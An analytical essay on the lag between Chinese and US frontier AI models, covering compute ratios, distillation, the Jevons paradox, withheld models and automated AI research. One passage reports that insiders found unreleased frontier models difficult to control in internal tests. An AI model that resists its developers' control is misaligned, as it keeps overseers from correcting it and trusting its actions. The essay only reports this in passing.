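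The gap of 44 percentage points probably corresponds to a few months. In CAISI's tests earlier that month, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. K3 scored below GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old when K3 came out. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, whose cyber skills CAISI had judged similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. So K3 was roughly three to five months behind at writing exploits, although the scores come from separate runs and aren't perfectly comparable. The gap in scores was so large because the leaders had improved very quickly. AISI had described the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April as one of the largest it had seen.

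The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's poor score may be a sign that Moonshot relied on distillation. According to Scaling01, leading companies block their models from answering dangerous questions about hacking, so a model distilled from those answers would learn little about hacking and should be weaker at it than at other things. But CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the opposite pattern, with a lag of about four months in cyber skills and six months overall.

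Later cyber scores may be an even weaker measure of Moonshot's general progress. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out attacks.

### Models that leaders keep to themselves

All these lags start from public release dates, but leaders have usually had their models for some time by then. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April and released Fable 5, a closely related model, to the public on 9 June. K3's lag behind Anthropic would be about three and a half months longer if counted from 24 February instead of 9 June.

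Followers also take time to release a finished model, so only the difference between leaders' and followers' delays should be added to the lag. Scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough safety testing adds about a month. These delays don't explain why followers have seemed to catch up faster, because leaders' delays used to be longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training, compared with about 114 days between Mythos Preview's likely completion and the release of Fable 5.

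### What the lags imply about compute

Solving the lag formula for G gives the yearly growth in the follower's effective compute that would produce a given lag at a given compute ratio. The tenfold ratio here comes from comparing Anthropic's compute spending with that of MiniMax and Z.AI.

For comparison, suppose better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, which is the older standard estimate. Suppose also that the follower's raw compute grows 4.5-fold a year, roughly what it would get from tripling its budget and buying chips with 1.5 times the performance per dollar. G is then 13.5, and the predicted lag is nearly 11 months. The last column of the table uses this G to show how large the leader's advantage would have to be to produce each lag.

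| Lag | G needed with a tenfold lead | Part of G due to better methods | Lead that fits if G is 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1,000 | 220 | 2.4-fold |
| 7 months | 52 | 12 | 4.6-fold |
| 9 months | 22 | 5 | 7-fold |
| 10.6 months | 13.5 | 3 | 10-fold |

Better methods and growth in raw compute can explain a seven-month lag. Methods would have to improve about 12-fold a year, which is close to Ho's best guess of tenfold for catch-up progress. With Ho's figure and the same growth in raw compute, the predicted lag is 7.3 months. For a four-month lag, methods would have to improve 220-fold a year, which is well above Ho's 80% interval of 2 to 50. K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag would imply that effective compute grows about 500,000-fold a year, which is implausible, so lags this short must have other causes.

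Tuning to benchmarks is the explanation with the most direct support. If the private tests are right and the true lag is eight to ten months, G needs to be only 16 to 32. A ten-month lag is close to the prediction from the old threefold estimate. The four-month lags would then mostly reflect public tests and generous rules for calling two models equal.

Followers' use of leaders' models could also explain much of the difference. With the fourfold saving from distillation assumed earlier and G at 13.5, the predicted lag drops from nearly 11 months to a little over four. Combining that saving with Ho's higher estimate would probably count some distillation twice.

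Timing limits how far distillation can explain why K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 52 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which left little time to collect Fable 5.1's answers and train on them. Moonshot could have done some of this, since Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, not a new model. But if Claude's answers helped, most of that help must have come from earlier versions, which were weaker than Fable 5.1.

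Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 don't support the third possibility, that the gap in training compute is smaller than the gap in spending. They put GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a speculative figure, and Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24, an elevenfold difference. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI in less than six months, so on these figures Moonshot got close with far less compute.

The compute gap may have been smaller by mid-2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 cites estimates of around 3 trillion for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Size is only a rough guide to training compute, but if the two companies used similar amounts, K3's short lag would be much less surprising. It would also be temporary if the leaders' next models were much larger, as scaling01 expected. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, going by Bogaart and colleagues' estimate that 72% of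 the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. With G at 13.5, a sevenfold compute gap gives a lag of nine months.

These explanations overlap, and the published data can't show how much each contributes. The most likely combination is a true lag of six to nine months on general abilities, which public benchmarks make look two to four months shorter. The lag would be this short because methods improve roughly tenfold a year, partly thanks to the leaders' own models.

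Compute also explains less about individual companies than the formula suggests. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, yet its Ergo was further behind the frontier at release than K3 or K3.1 Pro. In July, scaling01 found that Google, which has more compute than any Chinese developer, had fallen behind the leading Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index. By October, its Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1 on the ECI. A company with plenty of chips can still fall several months behind because of poor research decisions or different priorities, then catch up within a few months.

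## Whether cheaper AI raises demand for large clusters

Large clusters could stay valuable even if rivals match every new model within months. As AI gets cheaper, people use more of it, and if use grows faster than efficiency, the world needs more chips. This idea is older than computers, but it became a standard reply to worries about cheap AI in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 set off a fall in technology shares.

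### Coal, rebound and elasticity

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain faced rising coal costs. He thought more efficient engines would increase coal use, because they would make the economy expand and a larger economy would burn more coal. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* quotes a more comforting view, that better engines could do many times more work while coal use stayed level or fell. Jevons called this "wholly a confusion of ideas".

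Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect, and usually express it as a share of the expected saving. If a better engine should save ten tons of coal but its owner runs it more and saves only six, the rebound is 40%. If the rebound exceeds 100%, total use rises, which is the Jevons paradox. Rebounds are typically below 100%. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) cites 55% for manufacturing.

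Whether total use rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases grow when the price falls by 1%. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for each piece of AI work by a factor of A, and sellers lower their prices by the same factor. With a constant elasticity ε, customers buy A^ε times as much work, and each piece takes 1/A as much compute, so

change in compute use = A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1)

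Total use rises only if ε is above 1. The table shows what happens after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

| Elasticity | AI work bought | Compute used | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as much | half as much | 45% |
| 1.0 | 10 times as much | the same | 100% |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | twice as much | 211% |

Unlike better methods, cheaper chips lead customers to use more operations whenever the elasticity of demand is above zero, because each dollar buys more of them. Total spending rises only if the elasticity exceeds 1. The world's stock of computing power could therefore grow quickly without any Jevons paradox.

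The formula also holds everything but price constant, whereas AI models get better as they get cheaper. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for reasoning models has no natural limit, because extra compute keeps improving their answers. That is plausible for research mathematics or long programming projects, but less so for translating an email, where further improvement soon adds no value.

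### The market reaction to DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's share price fell by nearly 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10%, and the Nasdaq fell by 3.1%. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) attributed the fall to doubts about the heavy spending on AI infrastructure. If DeepSeek could build a strong model cheaply, the industry might need fewer chips than it had ordered.

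Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered on social media, "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that as AI became more efficient and accessible, its use would "skyrocket". Fortune (2025) printed his post along with a note from Bank of America analysts, who expected smarter and cheaper software to speed up adoption by businesses. Nadella had a reason to reassure people, because Microsoft was about to report quarterly results and investors were likely to ask about its AI spending.

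Supporters of a lasting lead cite Nadella, but he also predicted that AI would become a commodity, which fits poorly with their view. Sellers of a commodity offer interchangeable products and compete on price. Microsoft can do well in such a market by renting out data centers, but a developer that spent billions to have the best model could struggle to recover that money.

### Amodei's argument that developers reinvest the savings

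A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that when training gets more efficient, developers keep the budget and build a smarter model. His argument was about how much developers spend on training, while Nadella's was about how much customers use AI.

He illustrated this with invented numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If a new method doubles efficiency, the 40% model costs $5 million. But he thinks each improvement in capability is so valuable that companies still spend as much as they can afford and train a better model instead of keeping the savings.

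The same numbers apply to two developers, one with $10 million and one with $100 million. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the smaller developer reaches 60%, which used to take $100 million. If the pattern continues, the larger one reaches 80%, so the smaller one is still 20 points behind.

Amodei also argued that DeepSeek's low costs were unsurprising, and he called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek-V3 was behind the best American models by about a factor of two in compute. It would then have been normal for DeepSeek-V3 to cost an eighth as much to train as American models from a year earlier. He added that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, perhaps a half or a third of what a major American company had.

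Amodei leads one of DeepSeek's competitors and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but his forecast of spending has held up well. He expected several American companies to have millions of chips by 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier.

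Amodei's forecast about competition has been less accurate. He thought several companies could produce good reasoning models only because the technique was new, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as costs rose. Chinese developers have continued to follow the American leaders. Amodei put DeepSeek-V3 seven to ten months behind comparable American models, and the most likely lag in 2026 was six to nine months. The lag didn't grow in between, even though the leaders' spending rose enormously.

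### What spending and capacity show

Efficient models did not reduce chip orders in the year and a half after January 2025, when some investors feared they would. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $156.1 billion on capital investments in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, according to Mantell and Stewart. That put them on course for $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s.

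The computing power sold each quarter is still growing, though more slowly than at first. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips. Broadcom, a large supplier, wasn't slowing down. It shipped twice as much computing power in TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

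Companies order data centers years ahead, so their capital spending reflects the demand they expect in the future. Rental prices are better evidence of current demand. The hourly price of renting a given chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, although it would be expected to fall over time as newer chips deliver more for each dollar. The rise suggests that demand had outrun supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) similarly concluded in April that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to serve everyone.

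Token volumes have also grown very fast, with Fireworks at 40 trillion tokens a day, but they are hard to interpret. An agent may write thousands of tokens where a chatbot wrote fifty, and a newer model may need fewer tokens than an older one for the same result. Epoch AI's figure of 4.6-fold yearly growth is for the capacity to run agents, and doesn't show how much of that capacity was used.

Evidence from autumn 2026 pointed the other way. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, below zero at Alphabet and Meta. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page had listed a warning that the five largest spenders' combined investments would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. According to Reuters, investors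 worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction.

In January 2025 investors feared that the industry would need fewer chips, but in 2026 their main concern was whether customers would pay enough to cover the cost of the chips. Capacity can be scarce and still lose money for its builders, so the 2026 sell-off is weak evidence against rising demand. It is stronger evidence against the assumption that spending will keep growing at the present rate. Anthropic's third-quarter figures also cast doubt on that assumption, since its revenue rose by 45% and its compute bill by nearly 80%.

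### Estimates of elasticity

None of these figures separates the effect of lower prices from that of better models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tried to isolate the effect of price with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to models from many companies. Several providers often sell the same open-weight model at different prices, and those price differences can't reflect differences in the model's quality.

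The estimated elasticity is about 1.11. At that value, a tenfold gain in efficiency would raise compute use by about 29%. But the standard error is 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 1.5. At the low end of that range, the same gain would halve compute use, and at the high end it would more than triple it.

The estimate is also likely to be too high for the market as a whole. When one provider cuts its price, much of its new business comes from other providers of the same model, and those sales add nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore read their result as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They left open the possibility of a larger effect over several years, since companies may need time to find uses for cheaper AI.

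Another analysis of OpenRouter's data, *State of AI* (2026), also found that demand responds weakly to price overall. Companies with important tasks pay for expensive models, while hobbyists and automated software tend to use cheap ones. But it found signs of a Jevons effect for some very cheap, fast models, which people used for so many more tasks that total token use rose. Many other nearly free models attracted little use because they weren't reliable enough.

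Studies of cloud computing give no clearer answer. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013 and about 0.5 in a more recent study. Neither figure measures demand for AI. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity above 1, but from a simulation in which a 50% price cut leads customers to adopt heavier workflows. That result follows from the simulation's assumptions, so it is not evidence about the real market.

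The industry's growth alone can't show whether cheaper AI raises demand for large clusters. In a rough calculation, if the price of AI work at a fixed quality falls tenfold each year while spending on compute rises 1.7-fold, about the rate at which the largest companies' capital spending has grown, customers get 17 times as much work, as if the elasticity were 1.23. With Zhu's much slower price decline of 1.7-fold a year, the same calculation gives an elasticity of 2. Both figures are probably too high, because use would have grown even at constant prices as models improved and more companies learned to work with them.

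Customers also upgrade to better models, as Amodei described developers doing. A later version of the Demirer study, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, found that the median token OpenRouter's customers bought came from a model scoring 0.30 on a 0-to-1 intelligence scale in January 2025 and 0.44 at the end of the year. Analysts told Fortune (2026) that companies feel compelled to upgrade instead of pocketing the savings, and that agents use more tokens for each request. Total spending on AI can therefore rise even if few people would buy more of last year's model at a lower price.

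Total demand for compute has clearly risen while AI became more efficient, but it is much less certain that efficiency caused the rise, as the Jevons paradox requires. The cause matters for forecasts, because demand driven by better models could weaken if progress slowed, even while existing models kept getting cheaper. It may not matter much to a company deciding whether to build a data center.

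### Kimi K3 and the shortage of chips

On 19 July 2026, days after releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions because demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached its capacity. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote, according to Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to reopen sales in batches as it added chips. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. The company's full statement, printed by Yang (2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews, included a plan to sell the programming service separately from the general assistant so that Moonshot could match its chips to demand more precisely.

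This is not a clean example of the Jevons paradox. K3's subscription prices were similar to its rivals', so most of the new customers probably came for its quality, and a rush in launch week is weak evidence of lasting demand.

The episode is better evidence that a follower can match much of a leader's performance and still be unable to serve everyone who wants to use its model. This gives companies with more chips a commercial advantage, but the advantage comes from total capacity, which can be spread across many medium-sized data centers. Moonshot also planned to publish K3's parameters by 27 July, after which other companies could sell access to it. Moonshot might then lose subscriptions, but the leaders wouldn't necessarily gain them.

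### Why rising demand doesn't guarantee a lasting lead

If demand for compute keeps rising, the benefit will be spread among the many companies that own chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory) used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. The rest of the world's AI computing power ran other companies' language models, recommended videos and advertisements, or served cloud customers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the 2026 version of the study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, found that the number of companies selling access to models had grown sharply, largely because of open-weight models, and that no single model dominated across uses.

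No company has kept the largest cluster for long, either. The record for the most computing power in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI lists sites built for Google, xAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the record holders. Yet Meta was still trying to catch up with the leading models in May 2026. xAI, now part of SpaceX, owns some of the world's largest clusters, but it agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a rival with better models, for up to $15 billion a year.

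Rising demand alone does not create a lasting lead, but the performance effect might help create one. This effect is the extra capability that a leader gets when its large budget becomes more productive. The evidence for it is good. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained most of the performance of the best models, and developers have behaved as Amodei expected. But if followers get the same efficiency gains and increase their budgets at the same rate, the effect only keeps the leader the same distance ahead. It also does not depend on customers' demand being elastic, as long as somebody pays for the training.

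That makes revenue the more important link. A leader with the best model can earn more, buy more compute and train the next model before its rivals can afford to. Anthropic's results fit this description. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it then signed large contracts with Amazon and Google for more capacity.

Anthropic didn't start with the largest clusters, however. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. Its cloud bill for the year was reportedly a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Customers chose Anthropic's models, especially for programming, and the revenue paid for the chips. So there is strong evidence that revenue from a successful model pays for more compute, but weaker evidence that the company with the most compute will produce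 the most successful model.

Even if an advantage of this kind kept growing, the lag would lengthen slowly. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's AI compute and kept growing at those relative rates, they would have about 80% within five years. The ratio of the leaders' compute to that of a follower growing with the world total would rise by a third each year. If better methods cut the compute needed three- to tenfold a year, the lag formula implies that this follower would fall only one to one and a half months further behind each year.

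The revenue link also depends on funding that may run out. As the two companies use a larger share of the world's chips, they can keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry builds faster. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending would have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Raising that much money looks harder after the autumn sell-off.

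Slower budget growth wouldn't necessarily help followers. With G at 13.5, which assumes that budgets triple every year, a tenfold lead gives a lag of almost 11 months. If both developers kept their budgets flat, G would fall to 4.5 and the lag would grow to 18 months. But the leader would also advance more slowly, so each month of its lead would represent less progress.

A large stock of chips also lets a leader run more experiments. Amodei says companies use their extra chips to develop the ideas behind a model, and the spending shares of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.AI show that both leaders and followers consider experiments worth the money. But nobody has measured how many more useful methods a developer finds with ten times the compute, or how long it can keep them from its rivals. The setbacks at Google and Amazon suggest that extra compute can't make up for poor research decisions. The advantage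 could grow if AI systems did more of the research and the limit on experiments became compute rather than skilled staff.

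## Forecasts in which a compute lead lasts longer: withheld models and automated research

The estimate that followers likely lag by six to nine months comes from a period when leaders sold their best models and people did most of the research. Leaders now withhold some of their strongest models, and AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI. Either change could keep followers behind for longer.

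### What a leader gains by withholding a model

Withholding a model prevents followers from distilling it, because they can't train on answers they can't get. It can also hide what is possible. If OpenAI had kept o1 secret, the rivals that soon imitated it would have had to discover reasoning models themselves or hear about them from someone who had left the company.

Leading AI companies already withhold some models and capabilities. OpenAI planned to let only trusted testers use the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In August Anthropic described Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Generating data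 matters most for a lead, because Anthropic can train later models on text that no rival has seen. But Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models like this one, and Model 2 was a smaller advance than Mythos had been.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies were debating a broader policy of withholding, which would reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult to control in internal tests. OpenAI told her that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing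 so hurt the company. Neither company announced an internal-only policy. They are considering one for safety reasons, but it would affect followers in the same way if the motive were commercial.

Withholding models would take a while to slow followers down, because they could keep training on the models that are already public. Most would need roughly the present lag, six to nine months, to run out of stronger public models to learn from. Leaders also find it hard to keep quiet about what their private models can do. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so every rival learned that a language model could help with such a proof.

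### Homegrown and US-derived capabilities

The more of a follower's progress comes from the leader, the more withholding models would lengthen the lag. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 1 December 2026) divides the capabilities of Chinese models into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased reinforcement learning environments, espionage, returning researchers, and Chinese developers' use of American models in their work.

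The current lag alone isn't enough to predict whether American companies could slow down for safety without being overtaken, because that also depends on how much Chinese progress derives from US work. If Chinese progress were entirely independent, a six-month lag would vanish six months after the leaders stopped. If much of it derived from US work, Chinese developers would slow down too. In Gan's main example, where the follower copies most of its progress, closing the same gap takes twice as long. But nobody has measured how much of their progress Chinese developers copy.

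The AI Futures Project had used the same reasoning in August to argue for slowing American companies by law. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that such a slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

Of the US-derived sources, tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention, because its influence is plausibly large and it is relatively easy to fix. Withholding models would stop new distillation and deprive followers of the newest research assistants, but it would not affect smuggled chips, purchased environments or returning researchers. Some developers may not need distillation much. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told the company's AI research team in July that it would not rely on distillation (TechNode, *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely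 on AI Distillation*, 2026).

### What withholding costs

The most obvious cost of withholding a model is lost revenue. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group put annual recurring revenue (a recent month's sales scaled up to a year) at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. The figures for six large Chinese developers add up to about $10.5 billion.

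A company that stopped releasing better models wouldn't lose all of this at once, since it could keep selling the old ones. But followers would match those within six to nine months, and the price of a given capability falls roughly tenfold a year. The leader would then be selling what many others also sold, while still paying for the chips it had committed to buy. Since revenue pays for the next cluster, withholding models for long could eventually shrink its compute lead. Withholding would also be hard to sustain alone, because customers could switch to another leader that was still releasing its best models.

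Mills reports that some people think companies could avoid much of this cost by keeping their strongest models internal and offering access through products for business, science or mathematics. A customer would get a finished analysis or a proof instead of unlimited answers to any prompt. That would give a distiller less data to train on, although finished results can also serve as training data.

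Withholding a model does less to prevent theft than to block a rival's other ways of catching up. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, points out that in July a security startup, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. If a startup could do that, a government's hackers could probably do more. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as another state could take much of it overnight by stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets, or by distillation.

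Stealing a model would almost eliminate the lag in capability, but it would not close the gap in chips. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, somewhat more than the sevenfold ratio implied by Epoch AI's estimates. If both countries had the same model, American companies could still run about nine times as many copies, so they would keep a lead if the number of copies matters.

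### Measured gains from AI in AI research

Automated research could make the number of copies of a model that a company can run matter much more. A company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many research agents, whereas hiring good researchers doesn't scale that easily with money. In April, Epoch AI thought the gains from automated research were perhaps noticeable but "not game-changing". It expected that to change within a few years, and warned that the capability gap could then widen even if the compute ratio stayed fixed.

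By November there was better evidence. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks the model can complete. The horizons of leading models had been doubling about every four months, rather than every seven as Fogelson and colleagues had assumed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended METR's tests to much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

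Research also takes judgement, and the models did worse on tasks that require it. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One reason for the difference, Newsroom America explains, is that reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Agents may therefore speed up the coding in AI research well before they can decide what to study.

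None of these tests measures how much faster a company's models improve as a result. METR tried to estimate that from inside Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained capability about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

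The measurement of faster progress has wide error bars, and the share due to AI is an informed guess. METR says that the evidence often had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that it said "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make the estimate hard for outsiders to check. They also show that Anthropic thinks it has research gains that rivals lack and is trying to keep them.

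Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the highest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

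### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in response to METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. This follows from METR's figures if AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Unless companies deliberately slow down substantially, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

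Their methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The earliest comes from their main model, restricted to simulated futures in which AI is already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. The latest comes from extending the trend in staff estimates of how much AI raises their productivity. The methods aren't independent, because several rely on the same assessment of Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November at under 4%. Either progress was faster than they expected or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues call their attempt to explain the miss highly preliminary.

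The forecasters predict when automated research will arrive, but we can't infer from that date alone how long a leader would stay ahead. They think China could probably steal the recipe for training a system that automates research, and maybe even its weights.

### How the lag changes if the gains stay private

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor G_L each year and the follower's by a smaller factor G_F. If the leader starts with k times the follower's effective compute, then after t years

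lag in years = (ln k + t × ln(G_L / G_F)) / ln G_F

The lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which is the gap between them divided by the follower's rate of progress. Faster progress by the leader widens the gap. Slower progress by the follower widens the gap and also lowers the rate, so the lag jumps immediately and then keeps growing.

The table, which is an illustration and not a forecast, starts with a tenfold lead and assumes that both developers' raw compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Better methods currently cut the compute needed about tenfold a year. If research went twice as fast, there would be two tenfold cuts a year, which multiply to a hundredfold. The table uses the older estimate of threefold a year for a follower that loses access to the leader's models and methods.

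| Case | Leader's yearly gain from methods | Follower's yearly gain from methods | Lag at the start | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods spread as they do now | 10× | 10× | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Research doubles in speed and everyone shares the gains | 100× | 100× | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| Research doubles in speed for the leader only | 100× | 10× | 7 months | 15 months | 22 months |
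| Leader withholds but doesn't speed up | 10× | 3× | 11 months | 16 months | 22 months |
| Leader withholds and speeds up | 100× | 3× | 11 months | 27 months | 43 months |

Secrecy affects how far followers lag behind the leader at least as much as the speed of research does. Automated research shortens the lag if everyone shares its results, though each month of the lead then represents more progress. If the leader keeps the results private, the lag grows much longer, most of all when the leader also withholds its models.

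If METR is right, Anthropic's progress doubled in speed around October 2025, so in the third case the lag would have roughly doubled by the autumn of 2026. Public scores don't show this increase, since K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 within about two months. Followers may have picked up most of the gains or sped up their own research. Alternatively, public benchmarks may overstate followers' abilities, or much of Anthropic's extra progress may be in models it hasn't released. If so, the true lag has grown, but outsiders can't see it.

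### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Ten times as many agents don't do research ten times as fast. Many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and agents working in parallel may duplicate each other's work or produce findings that don't fit together. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This speedup is close to the square root of 3.5, and if the same relationship held for a tenfold lead, the leader's research would be a little over three times as fast.

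Phil Trammell makes a more general version of this argument in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI. Even with millions of automated researchers, he argues, progress could be limited by how well anyone can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. He considers this a parameter missing from models of an intelligence explosion, the runaway progress some people expect from self-improving AI. If a project can't make good use of more than a hundred thousand agents, a follower that can run that many loses nothing by having fewer chips than the leader. A better way of organising agents would raise the limit and help whoever has the most compute, at least until others copied it.

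Followers can also use the agents METR tested in November, because those models are publicly available. If a leader withholds its best models, followers can't use the newest agents, but they keep the older ones and any open-weight models, which they can run on their own chips without permission. They would be using weaker agents and fewer of them. That supports a lag between the shared and private cases in the table, unless the leader's agents improve so fast that a model a few months old is of little use for research.

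Diminishing returns could slow the leader more than the follower. As the leader uses up the easier improvements, each new one takes more work, while a follower can still find the ones the leader found earlier. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it covers only about a year at one company. Anthropic was also buying much more compute that year, which could have hidden an increase in the work needed to find each new method.
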